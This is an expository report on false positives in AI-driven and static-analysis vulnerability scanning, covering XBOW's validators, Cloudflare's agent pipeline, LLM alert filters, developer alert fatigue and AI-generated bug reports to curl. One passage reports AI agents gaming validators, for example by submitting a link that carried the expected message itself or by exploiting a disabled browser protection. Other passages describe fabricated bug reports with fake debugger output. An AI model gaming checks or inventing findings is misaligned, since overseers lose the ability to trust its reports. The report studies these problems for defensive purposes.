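The comparison links a failure to specific lines of code, but the failure can still be harmless. For example, a correct fix for a small memory leak would pass this check.

Researchers use the same pairs of versions to test reviewers that only read code. A reviewer that calls both versions vulnerable is probably reacting to something other than the flaw. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave an AI model 30 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. It judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs, while random guessing would do so in seven or eight on average.

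### Evidence the model cannot invent

AI agents can still produce false positives when they can run commands to confirm their own findings. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, showed an example in his talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. An agent tried to steal a password file from its target, but a quoting mistake in its command made it read the file on its own machine, and it counted the theft as a success. Dolan-Gavitt explained why such errors matter using the same medical test example as Axelsson.

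XBOW therefore used validators, which are automatic checks that accept a finding only if it passes a test the finder cannot easily fake. The AI agent supplies the evidence, and ordinary non-AI code checks whether the evidence is good enough.

The strongest validators rely on planted tokens. Before the agent starts, the tester hides a long random string somewhere outsiders shouldn't be able to access, such as a server file, a database or an admin page. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in somehow. Because the model can't guess the string, a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist won't pass the check.

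The validator can test for some flaws without hiding anything. If the agent reports that a website passes outsiders' input to its database as commands, the validator asks for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. It sends both itself and measures the difference in response time. If the agent reports that an outsider can run code in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the supplied link in an automated browser and checks for a particular message from the right site.

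A stricter validator rejects more false positives but also more real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of a flaw that lets an outsider read any file on a server. The validator could require one request that returns a well-known system file, which is easy to satisfy but also easier to satisfy by accident. If it instead required a program that takes any file name and returns the file's contents, hardly any false findings would pass, but it would also reject real flaws that expose only some files or that the agent can't exploit reliably.

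Models also look for ways to pass without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt showed three examples from the browser test. In the first, the XBOW team had forgotten to check what type of link the agent submitted, so the agent supplied one that contained the message itself. In the second, the team had switched off a browser protection in the validator, and the model used the gap to make its message seem to come from the target. In the third, the team accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence, but such messages were too easy to produce. Token validators are much harder to cheat, but they must be set up carefully. If testers leave a program's default password unchanged, the agent can log in as administrator and collect the token without finding any flaw in the code.

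XBOW used these methods on public software packages, attacking each one 100 times per type of flaw, and had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk. It had a backlog of about 650 more, because finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate. Almost half of the reported vulnerabilities were of one type, in which a link makes a website run an attacker's code in the visitor's browser. That mix partly reflects which flaws are easy to validate, so it's a poor guide to which are common.

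### Cloudflare's process

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company combined several of these checks when it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It first gave a general coding agent a whole repository, but one session usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of a large program before the model ran out of working memory. The company then split the work into narrow tasks.

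After a first group of agents has mapped the code, about fifty hunting agents work at once. Each looks for one type of flaw in one area, and can compile and run test programs. Before a hunter may file a finding, it has to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. This requirement is meant to stop reports such as "a user with write access to a database can write to it."

Ordinary code then checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the proposed test and patch are at least well-formed. A separate agent rereads the code and tries to disprove the finding. It gets different instructions from the hunter and can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare found that using a second agent this way removed much more noise than telling one agent to be careful.

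Next, the system merges findings that have the same cause. By June 2026 Cloudflare's database held 13,841 findings, which makes about 96 million pairs, too many to compare individually. Ordinary code therefore picks out findings that share files, functions or unusual words, and an AI agent examines only those to decide whether one fix would close several of them.

Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. When hunter agents confirm a flaw in a shared library, other agents check whether an outsider's input can reach the flawed code through each program that uses the library. If it can, the system starts new hunts in those programs. The company got better answers by asking separately whether the code is wrong and whether an attacker can reach it.

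Findings then go to a second system, which runs on another company's model, or at least a different model. It removes findings that somebody has already reported and checks whether each flaw still exists in the latest code. It also searches configuration files, internal documents and other records to see whether the flaw matters in the live service. Some findings are real flaws that are unreachable for now or filed against the wrong component.

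Cloudflare deliberately tunes its hunters to over-report because it wants to see minor weaknesses that an attacker could combine into a serious attack. A hunter that reported only flaws it was sure of would leave these out. Even without this tuning, models asked to find bugs tend to report some whether or not the code has any, and findings hedged with "possibly" or "in theory" far outnumber the solid ones. The company calls this bias reasonable for exploration but "ruinous" for triage, where a person or a tool has to dismiss each speculative finding. It also saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves.

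Over-reporting makes sense if the later checks take little enough effort. At Cloudflare, the hunting stage uses almost all of the computing budget, but the hunters write and run their own proofs of concept, so much of the verification happens during the hunt. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents spent most of their budget on verification. The work that still takes a lot of effort falls to engineers, who have to review the fixes.

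Even so, the company doesn't claim to know how many vulnerabilities it misses. A single run of an early, simpler version of its system found only about half as many bugs as several runs did, and the bugs it found tended to be less subtle. Repeated runs of the full system also keep finding new bugs.

### When all the reviewers agree

Some reviewing agents check a finding only by reading the code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* instructs its reviewing model not to reproduce or trigger any finding. The model must trace the code and choose one of five verdicts, which include true positive, false positive, uncertain and duplicate. This kind of review takes few resources and needs no test environment, but its mistakes are hard to notice.

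Agarwal's reviewers rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal gave most of the agents assigned to challenge a finding the claim without the arguments for it, to stop them from copying one another's reasoning. A model from another developer then reviewed the remaining candidates and caught about five more false positives. Reviewers of the same kind can easily share a mistake. According to research Agarwal cites, when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

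Reviewers can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they dismissed a calculation that could overflow because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal had another agent look for ways to trigger the overflow, and it found one that used a 4.8-kilobyte file. The flaw now has a CVE number. Nobody tested the other rejected candidates in the same way, so the 79% probably includes some real vulnerabilities. One operator ran the search and changed the method along the way, and Agarwal did not test how much each stage contributed.

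### Language models as filters

Static analysis tools produce thousands of candidates, and many researchers have tried using a language model to discard the false ones. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) does this with alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. For each alert, it gives the model the relevant code, the path that the suspicious data takes through the program, and a short guide to that type of flaw. The model must answer in a fixed format.

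Their best result on real projects was a precision of 100% and a recall of 91.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-5. These numbers are easy to misread because the study treats false alarms as the thing to find. Precision here is the share of discarded alerts that really were false, and recall is the share of false alarms that the model discarded. The test had 58 alerts, of which 35 were false and 23 real, so the results can be converted into counts:

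| Filter | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real vulnerabilities discarded (of 23) | Real share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 0 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 90% |

The small open model in the last row would leave developers with the cleanest list, but only because it discarded five real vulnerabilities along with the false alarms. GPT-5's result is impressive, but 23 real vulnerabilities are too few to show that it is safe, because a filter that discards one real vulnerability in ten would still have a 9% chance of keeping all 23. Two of the seven projects also supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two best models on the study's other test, a set of small artificial programs, but the worst on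 the real projects.

Later studies found that filters lose more real vulnerabilities than this. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) let AI agents look through the code before deciding whether a finding was real. On the same kind of artificial programs, the four static analysis tools together had flagged 98.3% of the programs with no vulnerability, and the best agent cut that to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs, or 22%. It lost under 3% of the flaws in which input reaches a command or a database query, but 77% of the weak encryption cases and 84.5% of the weak hashing cases.

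Xiong and Zhang also tried GPT-5 on 50 alerts from real Java projects, 19 of which were true positives. It dismissed between about half and two thirds of the true positives, depending on the software around the model, whereas in *ZeroFalse* it dismissed none. Part of the gap probably comes from how the alerts were labelled. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared each alert with the fix for a known vulnerability, while Xiong and Zhang mostly relied on one person's judgment of whether the alert described the code correctly. A filter that dismisses accurate but unimportant warnings therefore scores well against Iranmanesh and colleagues' labels and badly against Xiong and Zhang's.

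Agents did better than a model that gave one answer because they could look things up step by step. In a test on C and C++ code, the best agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real flaws. When it could not open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. A model that was given all the files the agent had opened recognised only 8 of the 22 false alarms. More freedom did not help every model. When run as an agent, DeepSeek's model wrongly called 145 sound programs vulnerable that it had cleared without one, often because its search had drifted to an unrelated weakness.

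Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, explain why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. A model can confirm a bug by finding one case in which the program goes wrong, but to dismiss a warning it has to rule out every such case. Their example comes from the audio code on Android phones, where a loop looks safe because a check first rejects any value above 16, but the program copies the 64-bit value into 32 bits after the check. A large negative number can therefore pass the check, lose its upper half and become 17, which makes the loop write past the end of a list. Earlier AI filtering and a human review had both missed this bug.

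Li and colleagues therefore had a conventional analysis tool, rather than the model, decide whether a warning was real. The model writes a small program that recreates the surroundings of the suspicious code, and the tool checks whether any possible input can cause the error. The system also checks that the model hasn't excluded inputs that could trigger the error. On 200 warnings, including 40 confirmed bugs, the system removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision, it wrongly dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs.

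The filters that lost those bugs were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they removed more false alarms, which were four times as common as bugs. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, an older machine-learning tool reached 76% accuracy on Tencent's warnings by labeling every one of them false.

Liu and Gao found another reason filters discard real flaws. They gave models notes from an analysis tool, some of them deliberately wrong. The models tended to look for and find a safety check that a note wrongly listed as missing, but they tended to accept a note that wrongly listed a check as present, which cut their detection rate for real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but a smaller and uncertain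 amount for another.

Another way to reduce false positives is to improve the static analysis tool instead of filtering its output. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports on rewritten versions of some CodeQL rules for Java. The new rules removed over 80% of the false positives that the researchers had reviewed, but only about 16% of those in the full dataset. They also lost some real flaws, keeping 87.5% of the known vulnerabilities.

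### What a successful run leaves open

As the curl scan showed, a finding can pass a test like this and still not be a vulnerability. Tests that use planted tokens have the same weakness. Dolan-Gavitt noted that many programs for home storage devices deliberately let users read every file on the server, so an agent can retrieve a token without breaking any rule.

A successful run also gives little information about severity. Agarwal's reviewing agents considered what an attacker would need first and lowered the severity rating in 8 of the 9 cases where Agarwal measured it. Ratings can also be too low. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit. Testing each bug on its own wouldn't reveal this.

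Flaws in logic or permissions are even harder to check because the program doesn't crash. If an application lets employees approve their own expenses, the code may run exactly as written, and a tester can spot the problem only by knowing who is supposed to approve what. XBOW partly addressed this by planting tokens by hand in places such as other users' private profiles, which led an agent to a way around the access rules in Redmine, a project management program. This works for flaws that expose secrets, but not for flaws like the expense example, which can be exploited without reading a secret.

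Weak encryption doesn't cause a crash either, and it's among the flaws that Xiong and Zhang's filter discarded most often. Running the software and asking a model can both fail for such flaws, so human judgment matters more.

### Who can run each check

Most of these checks need something that not everyone has:

| Check | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept on a local copy | A copy of the software that runs | Anyone, if the software is public |
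| Comparison with a patched version | Source code and a fix | Anyone, if the code is open source; otherwise its owner |
| Planted token | Control of the machine under test | Anyone who can install the software; for an online service, its operator |
| Timing or browser test | Access to the running service | Any user, including an attacker |
| Reachability in a live system | Its configuration, network rules and traffic | The operator |
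| Whether the behaviour is intended | Knowledge of the software's rules | The maintainers or owner |

For open-source software, attackers can run nearly all the technical checks that defenders can. They can install a copy, plant tokens in it and test exploits without the developers noticing. Source code also helps in finding vulnerabilities, and XBOW's agents did better when they had it. When the code is private, its owner has an advantage over attackers.

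Having the code doesn't guarantee a suitable test environment. Cloudflare's agents can file a request when they lack a tool or a machine, and by June 2026 they had filed 25,472 requests across 128 repositories. One agent requested a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to finish confirming a proof of concept.

Operators also know things about their own systems that a scanner can't see in the code, such as how much traffic reaches the affected part of a site. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, describes a service Cloudflare sells that draws this kind of information from its traffic data. The data can raise a finding's priority but can't show that a flaw exists. An attacker usually lacks this information but can test the exploit on the live system. The maintainer of an open-source library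 is in a harder position, because they have the source code but can't see how thousands of other organisations have set it up.

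## How developers respond to noisy warnings

False positives take defenders time to check, and they can also leave real flaws in the code, because developers who keep getting false warnings start to dismiss correct ones too. Most of the evidence for this comes from static analysis, which companies were using long before language models could read code. There is much less evidence about AI scanners.

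### Why static analysis over-reports

Static analysis can find bugs without running a program because many programming rules are visible in the program's text. For example, a program that locks a piece of data has to unlock it afterwards, so a tool can follow each path through the code and warn about any that locks the data but never unlocks it.

However, the tool can't determine which paths the program will take or what values it will handle. Zoncolan, which Facebook built to find security flaws in its website code, often can't determine which of several functions a line of code will call. It considers all of them to avoid missing a flaw, so some of the routes it follows may never occur. By contrast, Coverity, a company that has sold a static analysis tool since 2002, chose to limit false warnings. Its tool skips kinds of code that lead to many of them, sometimes whole files, and misses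 any bugs in that code.

Distefano and colleagues (2019) write in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that fewer false positives often mean more missed bugs, and vice versa. They don't give a rate for either error, because nobody has a full list of the bugs and judging every warning by hand would take too long in code that changes constantly. Academic papers seldom give these rates either. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found 43 papers that reported precision, 39 that reported recall and nine that reported a false positive rate. In 182 papers, the researchers used the number of vulnerabilities a tool detected as evidence that it worked.

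Even a precise tool's warning list gets noisier with use. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, explains that developers fix the real defects but tend to leave the code behind false warnings unchanged. Suppose a first scan gives 100 warnings, of which 80 are real, and the developers fix those 80. New code then adds ten warnings, eight of them real. Now only eight of the 30 warnings on the list are real, so its precision has dropped from 80% to 27%, even though 80% of the tool's new warnings are still real.

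### Why developers stop using the tools

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and had most of them use a tool during the interview. Sixteen worked at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought such tools were useful, but most also had complaints:

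| Subject | Developers with complaints (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool's settings | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives and volume | 14 |
| Using the tool as a team | 9 |

One developer described a long list of warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through" and didn't want to bother with it. Some participants thought they could live with many warnings, including false ones, if the tool presented them better. The study covers general bugs more than security flaws, and it relies on what developers told interviewers, so it doesn't measure how many warnings they actually ignored.

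*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes lessons from Coverity, which by then had about 700 customers. In the company's experience, a false positive rate above 30% easily causes problems. Users ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Low trust then leads users to label complicated real bugs as false positives, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks.

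If the first three or so warnings are wrong, people tend to write off the whole tool. They can also lose trust in it over a correct warning that they don't understand. In one sales trial, Coverity's tool flagged code that wrote past the end of an array, a kind of memory error that attackers look for. The customer's programmer insisted that the language allowed this, and after a heated argument he said they would have to agree to disagree.

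Coverity's tool remembers which warnings users have labelled false and applies the same labels on later scans. This deals with the build-up that Chou describes, but it also keeps hiding any real bug that a user has wrongly labelled false.

Users' reactions also changed what Coverity looked for. For many years, it left out checks for errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time, because its developers couldn't explain these errors to many users, though they could find them without much difficulty. When the developers had to choose between finding more bugs and reporting fewer false positives, they usually chose fewer false positives.

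Long lists of correct warnings also discourage people. Bessey and colleagues give a rough rule that companies with fewer than 1,000 bugs fix them all, while those with more record the existing bugs and fix only new ones. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it upgraded to a better version of the tool, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone his team's work.

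These are a vendor's recollections, and the 30% figure did not come from an experiment. But the vendor had a financial reason to understand why customers gave up, and it saw many more of them than an interview study could.

### The effective false positive

Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make it part of engineers' work. In 2006 a small team put the results of nightly scans on a web page, which few engineers visited. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the rest described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

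Finally, the team posted the warnings as comments during code review, when a second engineer reads a change before it goes into the shared code. Google stopped this in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool and partly because each could filter the warnings differently.

Google's next system, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but has much stricter rules about which ones. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (*Tricorder*, 2015) based these rules on the effective false positive, meaning any warning that a developer chooses not to act on.

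Under this definition, unlike the strict one, a correct report is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand the message and does nothing, and a wrong report isn't one if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read. Reducing false positives under the strict definition requires better analysis of the code, but under Google's, rewriting a message can be enough. One check warned developers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function, and about once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the function accepted only one type of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team explained this in the message.

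Developers at Google can click "Not useful" on a warning. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it, and the author can click to apply a suggested fix. Tricorder's team calculates

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

A "Not useful" rate of 10% or more puts an analyzer on probation. Above 25%, the team may turn it off immediately, but usually works with the analyzer's author instead. In 2014, the rate for the whole system was typically about 5%. The 2018 article reports about 250 "Not useful" clicks, 5,000 requests for a fix and 3,000 applied fixes per day, which gives a rate of about 3%.

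This differs from the rate of effective false positives. The formula leaves out warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything, which are effective false positives, and warnings that authors fix before a reviewer sees them, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

According to a footnote in the 2018 article, its first author chose Google's 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". It turned out to suit developers, but it shouldn't be taken as a general limit on their patience. The limit also applies only to code review. Checks that stop a program from compiling must have practically no effective false positives, because a false alarm would block correct code.

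### When the warning arrives

Facebook's experience with Infer, a static analysis tool for its phone apps and servers, shows that a low false positive rate is not enough to get developers to fix the issues a tool reports. Infer first ran overnight on the whole Android app. Distefano and colleagues say the team reviewed the results, believed it had got false positives below 20%, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best able to fix them, who fixed almost none. When the team later had the same analysis comment on new changes during code review, with the same false positive rate, developers fixed over 70% of the issues.

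Facebook's developers gave two reasons why warnings are harder to act on outside code review. A warning that arrives during other work forces them to switch from one problem to another, whereas in code review they are already thinking about the code. A warning about old code also often goes to someone who didn't write it, and the person who did may have left the company.

The comparison was not controlled, because the overnight list covered old code and the review comments covered new changes. Old code has already survived testing and use, so the bugs left in it tend to matter less. In a Google survey about the same kinds of error, developers considered 74% of those caught during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared repository. Part of Facebook's improvement probably came from this difference in the bugs.

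Google's attempt to show FindBugs warnings in code review demonstrates that good timing doesn't make up for noise. A one-off AI scan of an existing program has the same disadvantages as Infer's overnight list, because it produces many findings at once, mostly about old code. Developers may take a security flaw more seriously than an ordinary bug, but the Facebook case suggests that even a precise list can go unused if nobody has time set aside for it.

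### The recall that counts

A scanner that reports a vulnerability has found it, so the report counts toward its recall. The vulnerability is still there until somebody acts on the report. What protects users is

share of vulnerabilities fixed = recall × share of true warnings that developers act on

Developers who see many false positives may come to distrust the tool and dismiss its true warnings. They may also miss a true warning among the false ones without ever dismissing it. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks waiting, who can overlook a very important signal among less important ones.

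In the earlier example with five exploitable flaws, a defender who fixed 80% of them left the attacker a 41% chance of having a usable one. Now suppose that 80% is only the scanner's recall, and that developers act on some of its true warnings but not others:

| Scanner | Recall | True warnings acted on | Flaws fixed | Attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, but fully trusted | 80% | 100% | 80% | 41% |
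| Noisy, one in four true warnings dismissed | 80% | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| Noisy, half of the true warnings dismissed | 80% | 50% | 40% | 83% |
| Quieter, mostly trusted | 70% | 90% | 63% | 64% |

If a successful attack costs $1 million and an attacker with a usable flaw always succeeds, dismissing one true warning in four adds about $260,000 to the expected loss. Checking the 180 false alarms in that example, at $36 each, costs about $6,500.

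The quieter scanner finds fewer flaws but leads to more fixes than the noisy one in the second row. The noisy scanner is better only if developers act on at least 79% of its true warnings. A benchmark that measures only recall would rank the noisy scanner first in every case.

The shares of warnings acted on in this example are invented. Coverity's account gives a false positive rate at which trouble starts, and Google's and Facebook's records show how often developers fix the warnings they see. None of these sources measures how the chance of fixing a true warning changes as the number of false ones grows. There is good evidence from these older tools that false warnings make developers less likely to fix true ones, but the size of the effect isn't known.

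### Developers and AI scanners

Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, gave an AI scanner to 17 professional developers at Microsoft. CodeBERT, a small model, flagged suspicious code, and for most participants OpenAI's GPT-4 then filtered the alerts. On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in Python programs, the two models together had 80% precision and 32% recall. The researchers thought that was good enough to try on real projects, since an earlier study had found that most developers tolerate up to 20% false positives.

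The developers scanned 1.7 million lines of code from projects they worked on and got 170 alerts. During the interviews, they commented on 51 alerts from the combined system and considered only 18% of them useful. For another 51%, the scanner lacked context. For example, it warned that a web address might come from an attacker when the developer knew it came from an internal database. For the other 31%, it wrongly flagged harmless code as a known type of flaw.

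The researchers attribute the drop from the benchmark to missing context and unfamiliar languages. Most participants wrote TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of the training data. A lower base rate probably contributed too, since ordinary code contains far fewer vulnerabilities than a benchmark built from them. Developers also used their own criteria for what counted, so the 18% isn't quite a precision. One agreed that a warning about a key file described a vulnerability but dismissed it because anyone who could read the file could already read the passwords.

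Only 53% of participants trusted the scanner's alerts, and 30% said they had lost trust after frequent false positives. Wrong alerts with high confidence scores were especially damaging to trust. One developer began to doubt the scanner because its underlining started in the middle of a word. Still, 59% said they would keep using it.

These answers resemble the complaints about static analysis, but they come from a session with about 28 minutes of use. The researchers recorded what the developers said about their trust but didn't test whether they later dismissed correct alerts. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models people used for scanning in 2026, so the 18% is weak evidence about current scanners. Later models give fewer wrong alerts in many settings, but developers may take longer to recognize a wrong alert when it comes with a fluent explanation.

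Work from 2026 mostly concerns security operations, where analysts watch alerts from running systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications on using AI to filter and sort these alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tests in simulation whether better signals about an AI's reliability would improve analysts' decisions. It also proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work.

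Benson's *The Trust Gap Behind the AI Coding Boom* reports that security practitioners spend two thirds of their week checking findings by hand. The figure comes from a survey of 200 practitioners by ProjectDiscovery, which sells security tools. It relies on the practitioners' own estimates, and the company benefits if the problem looks large. The loss of trust in AI scanners is therefore self-reported, and these studies don't measure how many real vulnerabilities it leaves unfixed.

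### Teams that accept false positives

For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners who used static analysis for security, in fields including finance, car parts and health care. Nearly all preferred a tool that missed fewer vulnerabilities, even if it gave more false positives. At one participant's company, managers had skipped two static analysis tools for a minor fix. The fix contained a vulnerability that the tools could have caught, and it cost the company millions. Another participant's project had stopped using a tool because it missed too much.

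Several participants also objected to letting developers decide what counts as a false positive, because junior developers may not understand the consequences of a flaw and some people have reasons to dismiss a warning. One participant warned that developers can dismiss a new problem because it resembles something they have seen before. Bessey and colleagues saw the same habit at Coverity, but this participant concluded that people should review dismissals more carefully, not that tools should report less.

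Interviews like these probably understate the harm noise does. Ami and colleagues recruited people who worked with such tools, so those who had given up on them because of noise were less likely to take part. The participants also chose their tools by price, reputation, ease of use and pressure from their companies, not by how many vulnerabilities the tools found. Their stated tolerance for noise may differ from how they act when busy.

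Facebook's use of Zoncolan is better evidence because it shows what people did. The company tolerates more false positives for security and privacy flaws than for other bugs, but it limits who sees them. Security engineers can see every alarm from scans of the whole codebase. Ordinary developers get automatic comments only for the most reliable categories, and a security engineer on call reviews less certain alarms about new code. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or its bug bounty. People acted on close to 80% of its reports, so the tool was less noisy than the policy allowed.

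Google similarly shows analyses with more false positives as an optional layer in its code browser, where specialised teams can go through them. Both companies give uncertain warnings to people whose job is to check them, rather than to developers who have other work to do. A small project often has no such people, and it can't switch off reports from outsiders as easily as Google can switch off an analyzer.

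## Vulnerability reports sent to open-source projects and bug bounties

Many reports that outsiders send to a software project come through a bug bounty. The software's owner publishes what it will pay for, with rewards that increase with severity. Researchers search at their own expense and send in what they find. The owner's engineers, or staff at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, triage each report and usually pay only the first person to report a valid flaw.

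The software's owner pays nothing for a search that fails, but somebody has to check every wrong report. That work was bearable when a convincing report took a lot of effort to write, because few people made that effort for a finding they didn't believe in.

### Why the checking moves to the receiver

A reporter who cares only about money sends any report whose expected reward exceeds the cost of producing it. Suppose a report takes ten hours to research and write, and the reporter values an hour at $20. If the reward is $500, the report is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance is above 40%. If an AI system drafts the report in three minutes, the reporter's time costs about $1, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. Checking the finding first would cost the reporter far more than sending it unchecked and leaving the maintainer to check it.

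Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, describes the same change from the platform's side in *Needle problem?* (2026). He writes that AI has made reports so easy to submit that their validity matters much less to the sender. Obvious junk takes little time to close, but a skilled person needs an hour to disprove a plausible report.

Ellis also explains why triage teams spend so much time on plausible reports. Bugcrowd designed its queues to almost never reject a real vulnerability. A false positive wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting a report loses the bug and may drive away the researcher, who learns that the queue isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw might not report it. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but it relies on plausible but wrong reports being rare.

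### curl's record

The curl project opened its bug bounty in April 2019 and paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg estimated in a talk that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that someone usually replied to a new report within an hour, but that several people were usually needed to assess it. If an assessment takes four hours of the team's time in total, the team spent 24 hours per real vulnerability when one in 6 reports was real, and 80 to 120 hours when the rate fell to one in 20 to 30.

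Many of the bad reports described invented flaws. One from May 2025 claimed a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. The function the report blamed did not exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg called such submissions "terror reporting", and used the phrase again in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), where he announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

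Four days after the bounty closed, Stenberg thought that ending it might not make much difference. By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but the share of real vulnerabilities was back to its 2024 level. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The newer reports are too long, but they describe the code accurately and include working test programs. They still distinguish poorly between bugs and vulnerabilities, which he noted is also true of reports from humans.

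| When | Reports to curl | Share that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | fewer than two a week | about 1 in 6 |
| 2025 | three or four a week | 1 in 20 to 30 |
| April 2026 | about seven a week | 15% to 16% |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email from Anthropic | 11% |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | eight | none |

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. They were so worn out that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They reviewed code and took holidays instead, and described the month as a great success. In his weekly email *Daniel's week* (18 September 2026), Stenberg compared the year's CVEs with a forecast the project had made in May. The project had expected to publish 55 by the end of December, but it had already published 45 and had at least 20 more on the way.

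curl received about ten reports per day in the third week of October 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October. In response, the project has required reporters since 26 October to file flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, where curl's code is hosted. Only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of the submissions of the last few years could quickly be rated below high severity.

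### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

The largest single batch came from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans widely used open-source projects on its own computers and sends the maintainers what it finds. curl joined at its own request at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, about as many reports as the project used to get in three months of 2025. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium severity and 44 low. The email also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet assessed when Stenberg (2026) published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

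Each finding had its own report and a program to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested fix. Stenberg filed them as public issues over several days to spare the team. The verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Harmless bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The change proposed in the last report would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described. A maintainer who accepted it without checking would have made curl less secure.

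As with the five Mythos Preview findings in May, the quality of the batch depends on whether one counts only vulnerabilities or all genuine problems in the code. Of the 45 findings, 11% were vulnerabilities, but 41, or 91%, identified a genuine problem. Among the ordinary reports sent to curl earlier in 2026, about 15% described vulnerabilities and about 43% described harmless bugs, so a little under 60% identified a genuine problem. The scanner was therefore much better than the average reporter at finding genuine problems and somewhat worse at judging which ones mattered for security.

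Google's measure, whether developers act on a warning, gives another result. Thirteen days after the email, the team had dealt with all but eleven of the reported problems, so it had acted on about 30 of the 45.

The 11% probably understates the scanner's precision slightly. curl had been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some unlikely problems that would once have received a CVE now count only as bugs. It had also fixed dozens of vulnerabilities earlier in the year, which left fewer for the scanner to find.

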